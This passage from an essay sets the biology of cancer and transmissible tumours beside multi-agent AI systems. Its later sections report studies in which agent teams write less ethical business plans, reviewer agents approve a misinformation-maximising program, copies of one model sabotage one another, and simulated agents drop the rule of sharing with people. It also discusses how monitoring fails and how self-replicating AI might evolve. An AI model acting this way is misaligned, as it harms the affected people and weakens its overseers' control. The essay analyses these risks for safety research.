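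When some of the reverted yeast strains reproduced sexually with themselves, multicellularity reappeared, so even the yeast had not simply regained its ancestral genome. *Historical effects during experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2025) likewise found that the earliest adaptive changes in a yeast lineage had lasting effects on its later evolution.

### How far ordinary tumours evolve

An ordinary tumour dies with the patient, so it fails the standard, but its cells can still evolve while the patient lives. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this "re-Darwinization", because the cells of a healthy body have largely stopped being a population on which natural selection can act. In *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations*, Germain (2012) examines how far this process goes, using Godfrey-Smith's distinction between minimal Darwinian populations, which meet only the basic conditions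 for natural selection, and paradigm ones, in which selection can build complex adaptations step by step. Germain leaves out transmissible cancers and concludes that ordinary cancers are generally minimal populations.

Tumour cells have plenty of heritable variation, but a cell's success often depends more on its position than on its own traits. Bertolaso and Dieli also saw this as a limit on selection. In some cancers, notably myeloid leukaemia, only a small group of cells called cancer stem cells can keep dividing indefinitely, and they divide rarely. A useful mutation in any other cell soon disappears, as it would in an intestinal crypt. Melanomas fit this pattern much less well, so their cells have more opportunity to evolve.

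Germain also asks whether selection built the abilities of cancer cells in several steps. For comparison, he uses the threespine stickleback, a sea fish that lost most of its armour plates after colonising fresh water. Variants at four places in its genome each reduce the number of plates on their own. If each variant arises in one fish in a million, all four would arise together by chance in only one fish in 10²⁴, but selection can spread them one after another until some fish have them all.

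Many abilities of cancer cells need only one step. A mutant copy of *TP53* often blocks the working copy, so a single mutation can disable programmed cell death. A cancer cell can evade many immune cells by losing the same kind of surface molecules that devil tumours switch off. Some cells resist drugs by dividing rarely or pumping the drug out, as certain healthy cells do, while others lose the molecule that the drug targets. In each case, selection explains why the change spread, but the cell's existing machinery explains most of how the ability works. Germain accepts that selection may accumulate several changes when a tumour becomes resistant to one drug after another, or when a cancer first develops.

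Lean and Plutynski reply that an adaptation can begin with a single mutation, as mimicry in some butterflies did before smaller mutations refined it. They also argue that many of a cancer's abilities belong to the whole tumour, which includes the healthy cells it recruits. In an experiment they cite, prostate cancer cells formed tumours 500 times as large when researchers mixed them with supporting cells from a cancer instead of from a healthy prostate.

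According to Lean and Plutynski, a tumour reproduces by seeding metastases. Tumours with a more varied mixture of cells might seed more metastases, and if the metastases inherited this mixture, selection would act among whole tumours. They therefore think that cancer progression mirrors the major evolutionary transitions, with bottlenecks, division of labour and the export of fitness from cells to the tumour.

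Inheritance is the weakest part of this argument. Lean and Plutynski themselves write that single cells eventually establish metastases, and one cell cannot carry a mixture of cell lineages. They point to breast cancers whose gene activity remains similar in distant metastases, but this could mean that individual cells pass on their own patterns of activity. A cancer also has time for only a few generations of metastases before the patient dies, so selection among tumours has little opportunity to accumulate changes. Germain and Lucie Laplane answered in *Metastasis as supra-cellular selection?* (2017) that such selection is possible but unlikely to matter much in human cancers.

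### Cooperation among tumour cells

Tumour cells can help one another even if selection never acts on whole tumours. In *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*, Capp, Thomas and colleagues (2023) describe a breast cancer with two cell lineages. One produces a growth signal, Wnt1, that the other needs, and the tumour grows fully only when it contains both. In some brain tumours, cells with a mutant growth receptor release substances that make neighbouring cells without the mutation divide faster.

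Much of this help may not reduce the helper's fitness. A cell that attracts a blood vessel also brings oxygen to the cells around it. In 2006, Robert Axelrod and colleagues proposed that tumour cells often cooperate through such side effects, which they called by-product mutualism. This kind of cooperation requires no selection for helping others. Tumour cells can also reuse the signals that healthy cells use to cooperate.

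When helping does reduce a cell's own growth, cells that benefit without helping can spread, as in the ten-cell example, and may even destroy the tumour. Capp and colleagues describe this as a second cycle of cooperation and cheating. Cells that have stopped cooperating with the body begin to cooperate with each other, and new cheats can then exploit them.

Tumour cells also specialise. Capp and Thomas (2020), in *A Similar Speciation Process Relying on Cellular Stochasticity*, point out that these cells lose their original functions but can acquire new ones. In healthy tissue, a fully specialised cell usually stops dividing, but Capp and Thomas argue that specialised cells in tumours divide quickly, as they do in populations of microbes. Alvarez and Clairambault (2024), in *Phenotype divergence and cooperation in isogenic multicellularity and in cancer*, attribute cooperation among tumour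 cells to remnants of the mechanisms that build an animal's body. They favour the atavism hypothesis but write that cancer is "certainly not a new form of life".

A solid tumour resembles a new, poorly integrated group more than a collection of free-living cells. Its cells share a blood supply and sometimes depend on each other, but the group has no reliable way to reproduce as a whole or to control cells that exploit the others.

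### Which cases meet the standard

The table shows how long each lineage has outlived the body it came from and what it still needs.

| Case | How long it has outlived its original body | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tumour | It dies with the patient | The patient's body |
| Dog tumour | Thousands of years | Dogs that mate, and perhaps new mitochondria at times |
| Devil tumours | Decades | Devils that bite each other |
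| Soft-shell clam leukaemia | More than 200 years | Clams close enough for its cells to reach through the water |
| HeLa cells | Since 1951 | Culture medium and people to replace it |
| Reverted yeast | Its cells left their clusters within days or weeks | Food and suitable surroundings |

Transmissible cancers and HeLa cells survive, reproduce and evolve without the body that produced them, so they meet the standard for independent individuals. But unlike the single-celled ancestors of animals, none of them is free-living. Only the yeast, which was never a cancer, returned to that way of life.

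Such independence is extremely rare. *Open questions* lists only dogs, Tasmanian devils and several bivalves as natural hosts of transmissible cancers, although researchers may find more among other filter-feeding animals. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated that people developed about 20 million cancers in 2022, but no human cancer is known to have founded a lineage that keeps spreading from person to person.

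## What carries over to AI systems made of many agents

Transmissible cancers show that a new evolving lineage can begin inside an existing individual. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey cites them when he asks whether artificial intelligence (AI), a human-made tool, could become part of a new evolutionary individual. Other researchers have used transition theory to suggest how to build AI systems or to predict how groups of AI agents will behave.

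An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as writing code or sending messages, to complete a task. A composite AI system's behaviour comes from several agents working together, so the system somewhat resembles a body made of cells. The comparison is useful if it helps predict when agents that behave well alone will behave badly together.

### Transition theory applied to AI

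Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, consider whether people and AI could come to depend on each other so closely that they form a new kind of individual. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out three routes.

1. **AI systems that do not reproduce.** People keep updating these systems, which change the conditions under which humans evolve. Rainey places today's language models here and calls their condition "persistence without descent".
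2. **AI systems that evolve as separate lineages.** These could form partnerships with humans, as two microbes once joined to form the eukaryotic cell.
3. **AI systems that children inherit.** Each child would receive a system shaped by the parents' use of theirs, so families would pass on human–AI pairs.

Only the second and third routes could produce a new individual, because only in these could human–AI pairs reproduce as units. Rainey warns that humans might not control the result. When two microbes merged to form the eukaryotic cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion, lost most of its genes and came under the nucleus's control. Rainey acknowledges that the argument is speculative. It also concerns how people and AI might merge, and barely covers conflict inside an AI system.

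Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) come closer to that problem in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. They argue that in a major transition, the group gains ways to shape what its members experience and therefore how they behave. An AI system could likewise include a higher-level process that sets the rewards of its sub-agents so that each does best by serving the whole. They cite experiments in which such a process aligned a group of selfish learners. They add that intelligent sub-agents may be more useful, but simple ones are easier to control. They give cancer as one example of a change among the parts that threatens the whole and leads it to devote resources to policing.

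Moreddu and Levin propose "cancermorphic" computing, which uses cancer as a model for computer design. Devices that lost contact with a central server could form temporary networks, just as metastases survive without the original tumour. Overloaded machines could borrow capacity from their neighbours, much as tumours recruit blood vessels. Moreddu and Levin list several risks that follow from the model, including tasks that multiply out of control and machines that drain resources from others.

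Moreddu and Levin also claim that computers cannot currently get cancer, because their parts are passive and have no goals of their own. This is true of a conventional computer but less true of a team of AI agents, because each agent can pursue its own task even when this harms the rest of the team.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good behaviour in single agents carries over to teams. A system counted as aligned if it followed its developer's published rules for behaviour. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to single copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.1 and to teams of agents all running on that model.

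In ten of the tasks, the agents had to write a business plan. Each task was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, so the most profitable plan was likely to be harmful. The teams worked as consultancies whose managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told the single agent to simulate a discussion among consultants before it wrote its plan. An AI model then scored the plans for business value and ethics.

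The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend articles from a news collection that included misinformation, choosing ones that would attract many views. The second had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis while keeping costs low. The researchers scored these programs by running them.

On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Shen and colleagues give the example of a task about bank loans, scored from 0 to 1. The single agent refused to target the bank's most profitable customers because this would be predatory lending, and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed loans for people in low-income areas, with automatic offers to refinance, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

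Single agents refused tasks more often than teams did, which raised their ethics scores, but refusals explained only about 22 per cent of the gap in scores on the business plans. People who rated 74 of the plans without knowing which system had written them also gave the teams lower ethics scores, averaging 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

The researchers found two likely causes in the records of the teams' work. Managers divided the tasks, and agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did not consider ethics. Single agents, which saw the whole problem, always did. Some team members raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

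The size of the gap depended on the model. The table shows how much lower teams scored on ethics than single agents did.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business plans | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly closed in two kinds of task but was unchanged in the third. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, although one of them, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. All the models date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to later ones.

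A team can lack a property that each of its members has when tested alone. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that this is often true of safety properties. Agents that each accept correction may resist it as a group, and a group may have dangerous abilities that none of its members has. Anderson thinks recent incidents support this view, but notes that it is unclear how strongly the agents influenced one another.

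Failures of this kind can occur without evolution, so each parallel with multicellular bodies must be tested separately. Researchers have compared monitoring among agents to policing and described how the parts of a larger unit lose their independence. The comparisons with clones, bottlenecks and germlines are inferences from the biology.

### Shared weights as clonality

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on its context, the text it is working from. Agents running on the same model have identical weights, much as the cells of a body have nearly identical genomes. If identical weights made the agents clones in the sense that matters for cooperation, they should have little reason to fight.

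In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one model were told to translate the same software into three different programming languages. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies began to sabotage one another's work. The conflict ended in a truce in 98 per cent of runs with Claude Mythos 5, but in most runs with two older models it ended by force or was never settled.

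Relatedness can explain part of this result. The three agents had the same weights but were instructed to pursue different goals, much as a mutant cell differs from its neighbours only at the gene that affects its behaviour.

The parallel with cells does not explain why copies of a model would cooperate. Related cells help one another because this spreads the genes they share, but an agent gains nothing comparable when another copy of its model succeeds. Differences between models suggest that whether copies cooperate depends on their training and instructions. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinator made them more likely to defer to other agents.

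Identical weights make agents behave alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their version of the code. In another Anthropic experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117. The agents failed together because they all responded to the shortage in the same way. They were not cheating, since none of them gained from the others' restraint.

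### Restarting from one checked copy as a bottleneck

A developer can shut down a composite system, discard everything its agents have accumulated, and restart them all from one copy that has passed a safety test. Like the single-cell bottleneck, this makes the parts uniform again, but any fault in the copy will be in every agent.

Suppose each version of an agent has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault. If 100 agents come from 100 independent versions, on average one will be faulty, and the chance that all 100 are faulty is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. If they are all copies of one version, the average is still one, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 are faulty.

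Organisms benefit from concentrating faults in this way because a parent can have many offspring, and selection removes the faulty ones. A developer who restarts one system gets only one successor, so the developer has to rely on the safety test, instead of selection, to reject it if it is faulty.

Testing a single copy may not be enough. Selection acts on the whole animal that grows from an egg, including how its cells work together. In the bank loan task, the single agent would have passed an ethics test that a team of its copies failed. Every member already ran on the same model, so restarting the team from one copy would not have solved the problem. A closer equivalent of selection among organisms would be to build several teams, test each at work and keep only those that behave well.

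Anderson adds that any process that removes rogue groups of agents will favour the groups with the most persistent goals. A restart avoids this only if nothing from the old group survives.

### Barring working memory from successors as a germline

Agents can keep notes as they work and pass them on to their replacements. If a developer prevents the transfer, whatever an agent has picked up disappears when the agent stops, as a somatic mutation disappears when an animal dies. The weights and original instructions would then correspond to the germline, and the notes to the soma.

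In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the economist Sylvain Chassang simulated what can happen without such a barrier. The simulation had 100 farms run by AI agents, half growing barley and half growing hops. Each agent followed a "constitution", a short list of written principles. At first, one principle required each agent to give people at least half of the beer it made. The agents invested the rest in expansion.

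In every round, 40 farms closed and new ones replaced them. Agents that had invested more were more likely to win a new farm, which inherited their constitution. After each round, all agents revised their constitutions to include what they had learned. When the constitution contained no rules about trading partners, people received only 14 per cent of the beer produced over 100 rounds. The principle of sharing usually weakened gradually or was replaced by notes about growth and seed yields.

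These agents used the constitution as both working memory and inheritance, so they had no separate germline. Chassang did not test a version in which each new farm received the original constitution. This would have returned 40 farms to the original principles each round, but also deleted useful information about seeds.

Even if agents could not leave notes for their successors, changes could spread in other ways. Agents working at the same time can exchange ideas, which Chassang compares to bacteria passing one another small rings of DNA. Records of agents' actions can also enter the training data of later models, as Anderson points out, so even the weights are not fully protected. Rainey compares retraining to the inheritance of acquired traits.

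The barrier also has the same limit as an early germline in animals. It can protect later generations, but an agent can still do harm before anyone deletes its notes.

### Mutual monitoring as policing

Rainey expects that if AI lineages evolved interests that conflicted with humans' interests, keeping them aligned would require policing, sanctions or choice of partners. Chassang tested a form of policing in the farm simulation. Brewing required both barley and hops, so each agent needed a partner. Agents could read a partner's constitution before deciding whether to trade, and if either refused, neither produced any beer that round. The table compares four starting constitutions, all of which told the agents to share their beer with people.

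| Additional rule | Share of beer given to people | Total beer given to people | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Refuse partners that do not share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners that are not selective about their own partners | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Relax these rules when sharing is rare | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Policing slowed the decline in sharing but did not stop it. In the last 20 rounds, agents under the first three constitutions gave people only about 6 per cent of their beer. Under the third constitution, policing also reduced the farms' beer production by 23 per cent, because the agents refused so many trades.

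A simplified model shows why strict policing can collapse. Suppose that enforcers give people a fraction *s* of their beer and trade only with each other, which leaves selfish agents to trade among themselves. If a share *u* of the population is selfish, the average investment of each type is proportional to

$$\text{selfish agents: } u \qquad\qquad \text{enforcers: } (1-s)(1-u)$$

When *s* is one half, selfish agents grow faster once they exceed a third of the population, while enforcers need more than two thirds. Chance changes can therefore tip the population towards selfishness more easily than back. With ten agents and rare mutations that are equally likely in both directions, Chassang's formula implies that all the agents would be enforcers only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Flexible enforcers last longer because they give away less and refuse fewer partners when they are outnumbered.

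Selection among organisms favours policing within a body, an advantage that these agents lack. Chassang notes that beer given to people does not help the agents reproduce and leaves them less to invest in expansion. If whole groups of agents competed, those that shared with people would therefore tend to lose. Both terms in the Price equation would work against sharing unless people gave more resources to the groups that served them.

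Monitors can also miss the problem. In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer approved a program designed to maximise misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced one itself. Anderson recommends running monitors on a different model from the agents they watch, preferably one from another family, because copies of the same model may fail in the same way.

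### Agents that cannot work alone as exported fitness

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that the parts of a new individual tend to become simpler and more dependent on each other. Michod calls this loss of independence the export of fitness.

AI agents can divide labour without becoming dependent in this way. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with identical instructions searched software for security flaws and learned to specialise in different kinds. Specialised agents can keep all their model's abilities. In the consultancy teams, the agent that made only financial projections ran on the same model that could write a whole plan alone. New instructions could make that agent a generalist again, whereas a liver cell has no comparable way to return to independent life.

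Designers can make agents more dependent on each other by withholding tools, data or permissions, so that each agent can achieve little without the others. This gives the other agents some control over it, as the need for a trading partner did on the farms. Chassang warns that such control would fail if production became concentrated and integrated, because a producer that needs no partners loses nothing when others refuse to trade.

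Dependence does not ensure good behaviour, either, as tumour cells show.

### Why most agent teams cannot develop cancer

Selection among cells requires variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. The teams in Shen's study met only the first condition, since their agents had different roles but none produced successors that inherited its behaviour. When agents stopped writing to colleagues who had raised ethical concerns, those colleagues lost influence over the plan, but this was not selection, because no agent reproduced.

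Levin's theory seems to fit these teams only partly. It describes cancer as a loss of shared goals and does not require selection, and agents with narrow jobs did stop considering the task as a whole. But their managers had given them those jobs from the start, so they had not abandoned a larger goal. Shen and colleagues instead compare the teams to human organisations in which information fails to reach the people who need it, which requires fewer assumptions.

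Groups can also fail without any conflict, when they have no cheats to remove. Anthropic's researchers divided the facts about a decision among four agents so that the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice. To choose correctly, the agents had to share what each of them alone knew. Groups running on Mythos 5 succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

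Selection could act on the text that agents exchange even if it does not act on the agents. Ideas and instructions can change as agents copy them, and some may spread more widely than others. Chassang finds evidence of this in reports on a 2026 security incident, although the reports do not suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves.

Anderson suggests that ambitious goals may spread most easily, because agents that pursue them have more reason to seek help. Anderson calls the idea speculative and cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of harmful ideas is currently easy to counter. If selection does act on messages, an agent is more like the host of an infection than a cancer cell.

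### What would make the biology apply

Selection would act on individual agents if they could copy and modify themselves and some versions gained more computing power and made more copies. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in April 2026 that such "evolvable AI" may soon emerge. In their abstract, quoted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they cite evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, and agents that improve or deploy themselves. They propose controlling replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material.

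The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but he thinks they exaggerate how close it is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that much of the work on evolving AI is closer to domestication, because people set the tests and control which systems reproduce. Müller and colleagues make a similar distinction between "breeder" settings, where people choose what to copy, and "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises without human control. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the principle that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions against serious harm.

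In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators will find the distinction hard to use unless they can measure when a system has become evolvable.

Breeders could supply what Chassang's simulation lacked by copying only the systems that treat people well. But the result depends on what they select for. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institution, warns that selection is likely to favour greater cognitive ability, which could weaken human control. Selecting among Shen's systems on business results alone would have favoured the less ethical ones.

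Even agents that copied themselves would resemble free-living microbes rather than cancer cells if they only competed with each other for computing power. Chassang's farms are such a population, and selfish agents spread among them much as cheating *Pseudomonas* mutants spread in infected lungs. An equivalent of cancer could arise only after whole teams had begun to reproduce and compete as units, so that selection could favour agents that worked together for the team.

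*From Firms to Computation* (2025) models AI agents within firms as replicating units under selection for accurate prediction and profit. Firms themselves do not normally reproduce in the evolutionary sense, but Rainey suggests that AI could change this. If a business stored its routines, knowledge and decision rules in AI systems, those systems could be set up elsewhere with new staff, and the new business would resemble its parent.

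An agent inside such a business would meet the conditions for cancer if it made more copies of itself at the business's expense and passed on the tendency to do so. Its lineage would end with the business unless it could spread to another, as a transmissible cancer does.
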